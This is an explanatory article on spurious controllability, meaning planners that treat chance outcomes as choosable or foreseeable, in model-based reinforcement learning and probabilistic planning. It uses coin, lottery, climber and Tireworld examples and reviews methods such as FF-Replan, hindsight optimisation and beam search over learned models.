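# Planning agents that treat chance as controllable: spurious controllability in model-based reinforcement learning

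## What a planner chooses and what chance decides

Spurious controllability is an error in automated planning in which an agent chooses actions as if it could control random events or foresee their outcomes. This makes the agent overrate gambles. For example, it may buy a lottery ticket because the ticket wins in one possible future, even though it has the odds exactly right. The error occurs in classical planning under uncertainty and in model-based reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which an agent consults a model of its surroundings before it acts.

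Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an external environment. The agent chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, and the environment returns a new observation. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, discounted or not, and the agent's goal is a policy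 with the highest expected return. The expected return is the average over all possible chance outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

A world model, which a programmer supplies or the agent learns from data, takes a state and an action and predicts what follows. A planner searches this model for actions with a high predicted return. One common planner is the cross-entropy method. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a version that draws 300 candidate action sequences, runs each through the world model, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost (reward with the sign reversed), and draws new candidates that resemble those 30. It runs this loop 30 times. In most applications, the agent then carries out the first part of the winning plan, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there.

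### Maximise over actions, average over chance

What should the planner do about the things it cannot choose? Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, state the rule in a sentence: an optimal policy maximises over what it controls, its actions, and takes expectations over what it does not control, such as the environment's transitions. The Bellman equation, the standard recursion for the value Q of an action a in a state s, has this rule built in:

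Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward, γ the discount factor and T the transition probability. The sum averages over next states s′, and the maximum picks the best next action a′. The maximum is inside the sum because the agent sees which s′ it landed in before it picks a′, so it can choose a′ to suit that state. It cannot choose the earlier action a to suit s′, because it picks a before s′ is known.

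To see what happens when a planner gets the order wrong, or replaces the averaging by choosing, collect all the randomness of an episode in one chance variable w and write R(a, w) for the return of action a when chance falls out as w. The distribution of w does not depend on a. That may look like a restriction, since real actions often change the odds, but the notation can absorb this. Let w be a random number between 0 and 1, and let one lottery ticket win when w is below 0.01 and two tickets when w is below 0.02. The agent has honest influence over its chance of winning and still has none over w. Three quantities now fall into a fixed order:

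max_a E_w[R(a, w)] ≤ E_w[max_a R(a, w)] ≤ max_{a,w} R(a, w)

The left term is the best achievable return, where E_w is the average over w. The middle term is the clairvoyant value, the average return of an agent that learns w before it acts. The right term is joint maximisation, the best combination of an action and an outcome.

For any outcome w and action a, R(a, w) is at most the return of the best action for w. This remains true when both sides are averaged over w. Since it holds for every a, it holds for the action with the highest average return, which proves the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand inequality, the return of the best action for each w is at most the largest return anywhere in the game, so the average of these returns over w is too.

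The left-hand gap is what decision analysts call the value of perfect information, the gain in average return from knowing w before acting. It is zero when one action is best whatever happens. The right-hand gap is zero when an agent that knows w can do equally well under every outcome. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) makes a closely related comparison for Markov decision processes, in which an agent that can choose freely among the reachable next states always does at least as well as an agent in an environment with the same connections and more randomness. When nothing is random, all three quantities are equal. A planner with the error can therefore do perfectly well on deterministic benchmarks, and its designers may discover the flaw only when they move it to a task that involves chance.

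### Two small games

In the coin game, a tossed coin lies under a cup. The agent can either take a sure 5 and leave, or enter the game and call heads or tails, receiving +10 if the call is right and −10 if it is wrong. Either call is right half the time, so the true value of entering is ½ · 10 − ½ · 10 = 0, and the agent should take the 5.

A clairvoyant computation finds the best call for each side of the coin and averages the results. Calling heads when the coin shows heads is worth 10, and so is calling tails when it shows tails, so the average is 10. Joint maximisation picks the best pair of call and coin, which is also worth 10. Both computations therefore value entering the game at 10, above the sure 5, so the agent enters and averages 0. Neither computation uses a false probability. The clairvoyant one weights heads and tails correctly, but it lets the call depend on a coin that the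 agent has not seen.

The two mistakes give different values in the ticket game. The agent chooses between a sure 5 and a ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The ticket is worth 1 on average, so the best achievable expected return is 5. An agent that knew the draw in advance would take the ticket only when it wins, for an average return of 0.01 · 100 + 0.99 · 5 = 5.95. Joint maximisation, which picks the draw as well as the action, gives 100.

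Only joint maximisation picks the ticket. A clairvoyant planner that must commit to one option now, and scores each by its average over the possible draws, values the sure payment at 5 and the ticket at 1, because no later decision remains in which knowing the draw would help. It overestimates the value of the whole game by 0.95 but still acts correctly, since an overestimate is harmful only if it changes which action ranks highest. Clairvoyance causes errors when the choice being evaluated is followed by another that depends on hidden information, as entering is followed by the call.

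### How false influence enters the computation

Spurious controllability occurs when a planner's computation treats the agent as able to influence a chance variable that it cannot influence in the world. In both games the agent's action and w are independent, but a faulty planner evaluates actions as though they were dependent, or as though w had a more favorable distribution than it does. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a single-author preprint that presents its own theory of agency, measures the effect in a toy world where an external schedule drives the outcome. It uses empowerment, the largest amount of information, in bits, that a choice of actions can carry about a later outcome. Empowerment is 1 bit under a model that wrongly treats the schedule as the agent's choice and 0 bits under the correct model.

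Few designers would deliberately write max_{a,w}, but a common shortcut can introduce joint maximisation. Suppose a planner runs each of 300 candidates once through a random simulator and returns the one with the best score. In the ticket game, if half the candidates buy the ticket, the chance that at least one of those 150 tickets wins is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78 percent, and whenever one wins, the planner recommends buying. This happens even though the simulator and every simulated draw are correct. The error comes from ranking candidates on a single run, where the score reflects luck as well as merit. Separating the two requires averaging many runs per candidate before ranking.

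When a planning method assumes clairvoyance, it is usually to save computation, because a problem is far easier to solve when its random events are fixed in advance. Hindsight optimisation, for example, draws several possible futures and solves each as if the agent knew it beforehand. The method draws random events at their true frequency, so the ticket game looks only a little better than it is. Its mistake is about when the agent learns the outcomes.

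Conditioning on success can produce the same error without any search. This method picks the actions that are probable in a record of past behaviour, given that a good result occurred. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given success is proportional to how often it occurs in the record times how often it succeeds. Suppose half the players in the record bought the ticket. If the target is a return of 100, all the matching actions are ticket purchases, however rarely the ticket wins, because the sure payment never yields 100. If the target is a return of at least 5, about 99 percent of the matching episodes are sure payments. The damage therefore depends on the target, because more ambitious targets take more luck to reach. Yang and colleagues use almost the same game, with a sure 10 in place of the sure 5, to show the failure in return-conditioned policies such as the Decision Transformer,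 a neural network that receives the desired return as an input. The policy conditioned on 100 takes the gamble and averages 1.

The world model may also lack the chance variable. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) illustrates this with the prize-or-frog problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. If the record omits the prize's location, it shows only that whoever opened box 1 found a prize, and so did whoever opened box 2. A model that fits this record perfectly will predict a prize for either box, but an agent without the expert's knowledge will find the frog half the time. With a reward of +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog, the predicted value is 1 and the true value is 0, as in the coin game but on a smaller scale. The location is a confounder because it influenced both the recorded action and the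 result.

Finally, a system may wrongly treat a latent variable as an action. Many learned models compress an episode into a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that summarises what happened, and then let the agent choose the value associated with the best return. This is legitimate if the summary records only what the agent did, but if it also records that the ticket won, the agent is in effect choosing the result of the draw. Yang and colleagues therefore require that the latent variable carry no information that is due solely to the environment's randomness. This mistake is harder to spot than the others because nobody has labelled which parts of the summary come from the agent and which from chance.

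### What the error looks like from outside

The two games show the most visible symptom, which is taking bad gambles. A second symptom is performing actions that accompany good luck but don't cause it. Suppose past picnickers wore sunglasses on sunny days, but the record omits the weather. Sunglasses are then correlated with good picnics, so a planner that works from the record puts them on to improve the afternoon. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a related case, in which a lever operates a door and the state of the door determines both a light and the reward. An agent that learns associations without their causal direction is likely to infer that the light also brings reward, and to learn a policy that assumes control over the light.

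Neglect of information and insurance is harder to notice because it consists of things the agent fails to do. If the coin game also offers a look under the cup for a fee of 1, a correct planner accepts, calls correctly and ends with 9, where the best it could do without looking was 5. A clairvoyant or jointly maximising planner already values blind entry at 10, so it declines the look at any price above zero and averages 0. A jointly maximising planner also declines insurance. A premium of 1 is worth paying to cover a 10 percent risk of losing 50, since the expected loss is 5, but the planner picks the best combination of action and outcome, which is no premium and no accident. This symptom is probably the most worrying of the three for anyone who has to rely on such a system, because an uninsured agent appears to be saving money until an accident happens.

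Skinner's pigeons are a famous example of animals appearing to act as if they controlled an outcome they could not affect, but they are poor evidence for any theory of why this happens. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed a distinct habit, such as turning counter-clockwise or thrusting the head into an upper corner. Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement, in which a bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when food arrived and is therefore more likely to be doing it when food next arrives. He compared this with rituals for changing one's luck at cards. The supposed mechanism involves no planning and depends on rewards already received, whereas a planner can make its error on the very first move, before it has received any reward.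 Later work has also cast doubt on Skinner's explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recorded the birds' behaviour through the interval between feedings and found orderly classes of it, with pecking near the hopper just before food. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The basis of superstitious behavior*, found a predominant pattern directed at the wall around the hopper. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, conclude from the later literature that much of this behaviour is probably typical of the species and related to foraging.

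### Why a perfect model does not help

Spurious controllability is easy to confuse with planner overfitting, a better-known way for planners to be too optimistic. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for behaviour that the planner has optimised to exploit errors in its model. Suppose each agent in the ticket game must estimate the odds from ten past draws. Nearly one agent in ten will have a winner among its draws. That agent puts the chance of winning at 10 percent or more and the ticket's value at 10 or more, so it buys, even though it averages over chance correctly. With a thousand draws, this mistake practically disappears. The jointly maximising planner buys even when it knows the odds are exactly 1 in 100, and would buy at one in a billion.

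Planner overfitting depends partly on the amount of data. Arumugam and colleagues give a bound, proved by earlier researchers, on how far any policy's value under the learned model can lie from its true value when the model is based on n samples of each state and action. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. It grows with the number of policies the planner may choose among, because a wider search is more likely to find a policy whose value the model overestimates. Restricting the search can therefore help. In small random decision processes, planning with a reduced discount factor, which shortens the agent's planning horizon, gave better results than planning with the true one, and the best setting moved back towards the true one as data accumulated. Neither more data nor a narrower search of this kind would help in the ticket game with known odds. The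 game has one step, so there is no horizon to shorten, and more samples would only confirm the 0.01.

Recent measurements show how strongly planners can exploit model errors. On the navigation task Wall, Tian and colleagues executed the cross-entropy planner's plan after every round of its search. Success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of their solved problems in this way, and six lost at most 8 percent. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, explain that good test scores for the model offer little protection because a planner seeks out action sequences that the model's errors make look better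 than they are, and a model that is accurate on average may be inaccurate on those sequences.

But this problem can be fixed in the model. On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the failing plans to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached a success rate of 0.82. Correcting labels would not stop a planner from choosing how the coin lands along with its call.

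A mistaken model and spurious controllability can both make a planner predict a higher return than it receives, so that gap alone does not identify its cause. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured the gap for several planners on a simulated task. Every planner was too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon and by somewhat more at longer ones. The paper attributes this to its method of fitting the estimate of future value, which gives high outcomes more weight than low ones. It found no evidence that combining gradient-based and sampling-based search exploited the model more than sampling alone. Giving the planner the true probabilities is a sharper test, because it removes optimism caused by a mistaken model but not optimism caused by spurious controllability.

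The same contrast underlies the distinction statisticians make between aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data removes, and epistemic uncertainty, which data can remove. Suppose someone has bent the coin, and before every game tosses it afresh and covers it. The agent doesn't know the coin's bias at first, but can learn it from a long record of tosses. If heads comes up 80 percent of the time, calling heads is worth 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 10 = 6 on average, so entering is better than taking the sure 5. But even when the agent knows the odds, it can't know how the next toss will fall, so it still has to average over both outcomes.

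A coin that has already landed under a cup is a borderline case of chance. Strictly speaking, it is no longer random, and lifting the cup would show which side is up. But even data from a million past games would not help predict how it landed this time. For the planner, anything the agent will not have observed by the time it must call heads or tails is a chance variable, whether the coin is still in the air or has already landed.

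## Planners that turn random outcomes into choices or know them in advance

Programs that solve deterministic planning problems are very fast, so some researchers who had to plan under uncertainty removed the randomness from a problem and passed the rest to one of these programs. FF-Replan lets the planner choose the random outcomes, which amounts to joint maximisation over actions and outcomes. Hindsight optimisation samples outcomes at their true frequencies but reveals them to the planner in advance, which produces the clairvoyant value. Both methods have outperformed planners that reason about probabilities, although they fail on some problems.

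### FF-Replan

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that converts the probabilistic problem into a deterministic one and calls FF, an existing deterministic planner, to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The agent follows this sequence until it reaches an unexpected state, and then FF plans again from there.

All-outcomes determinisation replaces each action that has several random outcomes with several deterministic actions, one for each outcome, and discards the probabilities. Suppose a truck reaches its destination 80 percent of the time and otherwise ends up in one of three wrong cities. After the conversion, the planner can choose among four actions, one that always reaches the destination and three that always lead to a wrong city. In one block-stacking problem, the gripper sometimes drops a block on the table. Yoon and colleagues suspect that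 FF found plans faster because it could choose the drop as a shortcut, since putting a block on the table normally takes two actions.

*Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post on research by Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux, illustrates the danger with their example of a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it carries a 40 percent risk of a fatal fall, which is a dead end. All-outcomes determinisation splits the unaided climb into two actions, "climb down and arrive" and "climb down and fall". The shortest plan is then the single action "climb down and arrive", because calling for help and using the ladder takes two.

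Suppose reaching the ground is worth 1 and each action reduces the return by 0.01. The unaided climb then returns 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.01 if it fails, while calling for help returns 0.98. Averaged over outcomes, the unaided climb is worth only 0.6 · 0.99 − 0.4 · 0.01 = 0.59, so the climber should call for help. A determinising planner that always finds the shortest plan instead maximises jointly over actions and outcomes, which gives the successful climb, at 0.99. (FF looks for a short plan but doesn't guarantee the shortest.) The planner ignores the 40 percent chance of failure, and would choose the same plan if 999 climbs in 1,000 were fatal. Replanning doesn't help, because it would be triggered only by the fall.

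### Why it won the 2004 competition

The version of FF-Replan that won the first international competition for probabilistic planners, in 2004, used single-outcome determinisation, which keeps only the most probable outcome of each action. This planner cannot choose among outcomes, and it plans as if the most probable one were certain. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems.

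The organisers' report, *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005), attributes FF-Replan's victory mainly to the choice of problems. Fourteen of the 20 problems in the overall ranking were noisy versions of classical block-stacking and delivery tasks, in which an agent can recover from a failed action by trying again. FF-Replan did much worse than most of its rivals on the other six. The table compares both versions' success rates on four of these six problems with the best rate that any planner could achieve, which Younes and colleagues calculated.

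| Problem | Best possible success rate | Single-outcome version | All-outcomes version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, goal version | just over 57% | 7 of 30 trials | 7 of 30 trials |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 49% | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 62% | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Zeno Travel | 100% | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In Tireworld, a car has a 15 percent chance of a flat tyre on every stretch of road, and a flat without a spare ends the journey. The shortest route has nine stretches and no spares, so it succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, or about 23 percent, which matches the 7 successes in 30 trials. A longer route passes several spare tyres, but a planner that chooses the outcomes never chooses a flat, so it assigns no value to spares. The competition result therefore measures the neglect of insurance described in the previous section. The planner mGPT, which takes the probabilities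 into account, reached the goal in 16 of 30 trials.

Towers of Hanoise is a Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which the agent may lose a disk while moving it. Moving two disks at once saves steps, but at the start it is much riskier than moving one. Younes and colleagues calculated that a planner that ignores the risks and minimises the number of moves would succeed 37 percent of the time. The all-outcomes version succeeded 11 times out of 30, or about 37 percent.

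Zeno Travel gave the opposite result. Boarding a plane there succeeds on only one attempt in 20, but the agent can retry without penalty. The single-outcome version keeps only the most probable outcome, which is that nothing happens, so it plans as if boarding were impossible and fails every time. The all-outcomes version treats boarding as a choice, retries whenever it doesn't work, and always reaches the goal. Treating chance as a choice is harmless when a failed attempt carries no penalty and leaves the agent where it was.

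Every planner did poorly on Exploding Blocksworld, where blocks may detonate when the agent puts them down and destroy whatever is underneath. Only the two versions of FF-Replan solved it in any trial, so FF-Replan's poor score there is weak evidence that reasoning about probabilities would have done better in practice, at least with the methods of 2004.

In response to FF-Replan's success, Little and Thiebaux (2007) worked out in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* which problems penalise a planner that removes the randomness. They called these problems probabilistically interesting. According to the blog post's summary, such a problem must have more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choice must affect which path it ends up on where the paths diverge. There must also be a dead end that the agent can make less likely through a non-trivial choice. Avoiding an action that can never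 lead to the goal is trivial, because even a determinising planner leaves that action out of its plans.

These conditions concern the probability of reaching the goal. When actions have costs, a planner can do much worse than the best strategy even if there are no dead ends. In another version of Tireworld, the driver can always call roadside assistance at a cost of 100. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. But Younes and colleagues calculated that driving the shortest route and calling for assistance after each flat earns −29 on average, while the best strategy earns almost 45.

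Little and Thiebaux considered a version that keeps all the outcomes as choices but penalizes the unlikely ones. Each deterministic action gets a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its outcome's probability. Adding these penalties along a plan is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the most probable single course of events. This solves the climber's problem, since calling for help works with certainty and has no penalty. But a single course of events is still a poor guide to how good an action is. Suppose one action always reaches the goal, through any of four equally likely routes, and another reaches it through one route with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. The modified planner compares 0.25 with 0.6 and picks the second action, even though it fails 40 percent of the time and the first never does.

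### Hindsight optimisation

Chong, Givan and Chang (2000) proposed hindsight optimisation for controlling communication networks. To evaluate an action a in the current state s, the method draws n possible futures w₁, …, wₙ, each of which fixes the outcome of every random event up to some horizon. In each future it applies a and then solves the rest of the problem, which is now deterministic, for the best possible return. The value of a is the average over the futures:

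Q_hind(s, a) = (1/n) Σᵢ [r(s, a, wᵢ) + V(sᵢ′, wᵢ)]

Here r is the immediate reward, sᵢ′ is the state that a leads to in future wᵢ, and V is the best return from sᵢ′ for an agent that knows the rest of wᵢ. The agent takes the action with the highest average, observes what happens, and repeats this with new futures.

The planner no longer chooses the futures, so it gives unlikely successes their proper weight. In the climber's problem, about 40 percent of the sampled futures contain a fatal fall, so the planner estimates the value of the unaided climb at about 0.59 and chooses to call for help. In *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) found that a planner of this kind beat several probabilistic planners, including FF-Replan, on many problems, but they also gave examples where it goes wrong.

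Averaging the values is an important part of the method. The FF-Replan paper had sketched a variant that solves each future separately and takes the first action that appears in the most solutions. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, used there for another purpose, that shows how badly such a vote can turn out. A sailor chooses between two routes. With an east wind, which has probability 0.49, route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. With a west wind, route 1 takes 50 and route 2 takes 51. The vote picks route 1 because it is faster in 51% of futures, although it takes 74.5 on average against 26.5 for route 2.

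Averaging doesn't remove clairvoyance, however. In the coin game, the method finds the right call separately for each sampled future, so it values entering at 10, however many futures it samples, and chooses that over the sure 5. Once the agent has entered, the method evaluates each call by applying it in every future. It then correctly values both calls at about 0, but the agent has already passed up the sure 5.

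For the same reason, the method does not choose the paid look under the cup, which it correctly values at 9. An action that only reveals information can never appear better than skipping it, because the computation already uses that information.

Suppose the game is changed so that, after entering, the agent may postpone its call for a round at a penalty of 1. Calling now is worth about 0, but postponing appears to be worth 9 because the agent's plan lets the next round's call depend on the coin. The agent therefore postpones. The next round offers the same choice with the same two values, so the agent keeps postponing, losing 1 each time, for as long as the game allows.

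### Strategy fusion in card games

Card-game programs have long used the same technique under the name perfect-information Monte Carlo. The program repeatedly deals the unseen cards at random, consistent with what it has observed, solves each deal as if all hands were visible to every player, and plays the card with the best average result.

A situation in bridge closely resembles the coin game. A player who is missing the queen of a suit can often capture it by correctly guessing which opponent holds it, but each guess requires a different play. In every sampled deal, the solver has the queen's location and plays correctly, so the program counts the trick as certain when it may be an even gamble. It may therefore reject another line of play that wins more often. Frank and Basin (1998) called this error strategy fusion. The program combines strategies that are each correct for one deal into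 a plan that a player could follow only by knowing which deal is real.

Frank and Basin also described a second error, non-locality, which requires an opponent with hidden information. An opponent who knows their own cards steers towards positions that suit them. In those positions, some deals are therefore more likely than random dealing would suggest, and a program that ignores how the game got there gives the deals the wrong weights. The coin game has only the problem of strategy fusion, because chance doesn't steer play towards particular positions.

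Despite both errors, the technique plays some games well. Ginsberg's bridge program GIB relied on it and was among the strongest of the late 1990s. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) tried to explain why in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*. They compared the technique with optimal play in artificial games whose properties they could adjust, then measured the same properties in real games.

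One property, called leaf correlation, is the probability that the final choice makes no difference to the payoff. When it is high, wrongly assuming that the player can choose correctly at the end adds little value. Another, the disambiguation factor, describes how quickly play reveals hidden information. In trick-taking games, every card played reveals something about the deal, so the assumption that the player will know the deal later is partly true. In poker, hidden cards usually stay hidden until the betting is over. The third property, bias, is how strongly a game favours one side. The coin game is about as unfavourable as possible for this assumption, because the last choice decides the payoff and no hidden information is revealed before it.

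### Tying the plan to what the agent knows

Stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with uncertain data, uses a non-anticipativity constraint to stop a planner from acting on outcomes it could not yet know. The planner may keep a separate plan for each future, but if two futures have looked identical to the agent up to a certain moment, both plans must prescribe the same action at that moment.

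In the coin game, the heads future and the tails future look identical until after the call, so the plans for both must make the same call, and entering without looking is worth 0. If the agent pays to look under the cup, the futures differ from then on, so the calls may differ too, and looking is still worth 9. The constraint therefore corrects both the value of gambling and the value of information.

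With this constraint, the planner can no longer solve each future separately, which is what made hindsight optimisation fast. The number of futures also grows quickly, reaching ten billion with ten possible outcomes at each of ten steps. Progressive hedging, which Rockafellar and Wets published in 1991, enforces the constraint gradually. It solves the futures separately, penalises plans that disagree where they should match, and repeats until they agree. Sinclair and colleagues point out that it has only weak guarantees of convergence when a problem is not convex (roughly, when a solution that no small change can improve may still be far from the best), and that it was unworkable for problems as large as theirs.

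Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, take a different approach. They let the planner see the future but charge it for using what it sees. The charge z(a, w) must average zero for every policy that uses only information the agent would really have. In the simplest case, where the agent chooses one action a without seeing w, this gives

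max_a E_w[R(a, w)] ≤ E_w[max_a (R(a, w) − z(a, w))]

The proof has two steps. First, subtracting z doesn't change the average return of an action chosen without knowing w, because z averages zero for such an action. Second, a planner that picks the best action separately for each w does at least as well as one that uses the same action for every w. The inequality also holds for sequences of decisions.

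In the coin game, a suitable charge is the result of a call minus the result the agent could expect before making it. The charge is 10 for a correct call and −10 for a wrong one, which means the agent receives 10 after a wrong call. An agent that guesses is charged nothing on average. A clairvoyant agent always wins 10 and is always charged 10, so entering is worth 0 to it, which is the true value. After a paid look under the cup, the agent knows what the result of its call will be, so there is no charge and looking is still worth 9.

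This charge is ideal because it removes the whole advantage of clairvoyance. In a larger problem, computing it requires the true value of every state, and knowing those values would already solve the problem. In practice, an approximate charge gives an upper bound on the best achievable return, which is useful for checking a policy found by other means. If the policy earns 95 and the bound is 97, no policy can beat it by more than 2. Sinclair and colleagues object that somebody has to design the charges by hand, and that the problem must still be easy enough to solve once the charges are added.

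PEGASUS (Ng and Jordan, 2000) avoids clairvoyance by searching over policies. It first fixes a set of random seeds, each of which determines all the chance events in one episode. It then runs every candidate policy on those seeds and picks the one with the highest average return. A policy receives observations but not the seed, so it can't call heads on one seed and tails on another unless its observations differ between them. Sharing the seeds also makes the comparison fairer. In the ticket game from the previous section, a planner that gave each of 150 ticket-buying candidates its own draw recommended the ticket about 78 percent of the time. If all candidates share one draw, the planner recommends the ticket only when that draw wins, which happens 1 percent of the time.

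The error comes back when the planner uses too few seeds. With one seed, the best policy in the coin game is to enter and make whichever call is right, for an apparent return of 10. With three seeds, the planner still enters if the coin lands the same way each time, which happens 25 percent of the time. With ten seeds, it enters if at least eight tosses agree, which happens 11 percent of the time, and with 100 seeds the probability of entering is below one in a million. More samples help here, unlike in hindsight optimisation, because a single call has to work for all of them.

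More flexible policies require more seeds. Suppose every game displays a random serial number before the call. A sufficiently flexible policy could memorise the right call for each of 100 serial numbers, and would then score 10 on every seed but 0 in real play. All seeds would still share one policy, but this requirement would no longer restrict anything. In Ng and Jordan's guarantee, the number of seeds required grows with the complexity of the policy class and does not depend directly on the number of states.

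### Hindsight learning and its bias

Clairvoyant values sometimes do so little damage that it makes sense to keep them. Sinclair and colleagues study problems in which the only unknown is a stream of exogenous inputs, which the agent's actions do not influence. Their main example is a cloud operator that assigns virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) to physical ones. To a first approximation, placing one machine has no effect on what customers request next, and the rules for how a placement uses up capacity are known. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would have to learn by trial and error that its actions don't affect the requests. An operator that knows this from the start can replay a recorded day of requests against any policy and see how that policy would have performed.

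Their method, hindsight learning, runs a policy in a simulator and uses a hindsight planner to compute the value of actions in each state the policy reaches, given the requests that came next in the record. It then trains the policy on these values. The trained policy uses only past requests, so it can run in a real data centre. But the values it was trained on assume perfect foresight after the current decision, so with enough training it will make the same choices as hindsight optimisation, including entering in the coin game.

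Sinclair and colleagues analyse the resulting loss through what they call hindsight bias, the mismatch between decisions that are best in hindsight and decisions that are truly best. A short calculation gives the bound. Let o(a) be the amount by which the hindsight value of action a exceeds its true value. Let a† be the action with the highest hindsight value and a* the action that is truly best. Since a† looks at least as good as a* in hindsight, its true value can fall short of the true value of a* by at most

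o(a†) − o(a*)

The policy's total loss is at most the sum of this difference over the steps of an episode, averaged over the states the policy visits. In the coin game, the hindsight value of entering is 10 too high and the value of leaving is exact, so the bound is 10, while the actual loss is 5. An overestimate that is the same for every action cancels out and causes no loss, however large it is.

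This probably explains why foresight does little harm in the cloud example. Knowing future requests would help the operator, but by about the same amount whichever server receives the current machine. Sinclair and colleagues prove that the bias is small for many resource-management problems. They draw on prophet inequalities, which compare a decision-maker who sees offers one at a time with a "prophet" who knows them all in advance. Mercier and Van Hentenryck (2007) had already found something similar for hindsight optimisation in several network-scheduling and caching problems, where the total loss stayed constant however long the problem ran.

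In simulations with real request records from a large cloud provider, hindsight learning was the only method tested that consistently beat the placement rules already in use, by 0.1 to 5 percent. Reinforcement learning did not consistently beat them, even with a correction that uses hindsight to reduce the effect of luck on its estimates. Sinclair and colleagues cite an estimate that wasting even 1 percent less capacity through fragmentation would save a worldwide cloud service about $100 million a year.

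## Searching over actions and traffic together in simulated driving

FF-Replan had to split each action into its possible outcomes before it could choose among them. A learned model can lead to the same error without this step. If a network learns to predict actions and their consequences as one sequence, a planner can search for sequences with a high return. In traffic, many of these sequences have a high return because other drivers happen to give way.

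### Beam search with rewards

Janner, Li and Levine (2021) describe the Trajectory Transformer in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. It learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. A transformer is the type of neural network behind large language models, and it predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Here the sequence is a state, an action, a reward, the next state and so on. The method sorts every number in the record, such as a speed or a steering angle, into one of 100 bins, which take the place of words. It also adds the reward-to-go, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, so that the trained model can estimate the rewards that follow the end of a plan.

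Beam search, a standard way of generating text, keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each with several candidate items, discards all but the best, and repeats. Janner and colleagues keep the most probable sequences when the goal is to imitate the recorded behaviour. For a high return, they rank sequences by the sum of predicted rewards so far and predicted reward-to-go, and keep the highest. The search keeps up to 256 sequences by default, and the agent carries out the first action of the best sequence before searching again.

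Suppose two of these sequences start with the agent accelerating. In the first, the car ahead speeds up, and in the second, it brakes. The search favours the first because its return is higher. The ranking doesn't distinguish between an action, which the agent can choose, and the next state, which it can't.

The harm depends on how many next states the search can consider. In the settings Janner and colleagues list, the search samples actions from the 20 most probable bins but always takes the most probable value for each part of the next state. The planner then resembles the single-outcome version of FF-Replan. If the search can consider several next states, it behaves more like the all-outcomes version.

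An advantage of modelling actions and states together is that the search takes its actions from the model, so it stays close to recorded actions, where the model's predictions are more reliable. Janner and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for the planner to exploit the model's errors. But the protection comes from restricting the actions, so a planner could keep it and still average over the next states.

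### The five-state example

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the error with a five-state problem. From the starting state, action 1 leads to a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 leads to a reward of +6 or +4 with equal probability. The episode then ends. The average reward is 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2.

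A model trained on random behaviour in this problem should predict all four outcomes correctly. The beam search compares returns of 10, −10, 6 and 4, and picks action 1 because it appears in the sequence with the highest return. A Decision Transformer given a target return of 10 also picks action 1, the only action that produced 10.

An agent that knew both actions' outcomes in advance would take action 1 when it yields 10 and action 2 otherwise. If the outcomes are independent, it would average 7.5, between the best achievable return of 5 and the 10 that joint maximisation predicts. As in the ticket game, hindsight optimisation would still choose correctly, because it would value action 1 at about 0 and action 2 at about 5.

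Action 2 also has the better worst case, 4 instead of −10, so the example can't show whether a planner should average over outcomes or guard against the worst one. Villaflor and colleagues chose to guard against the worst.

### Separate variables for the driver and the traffic

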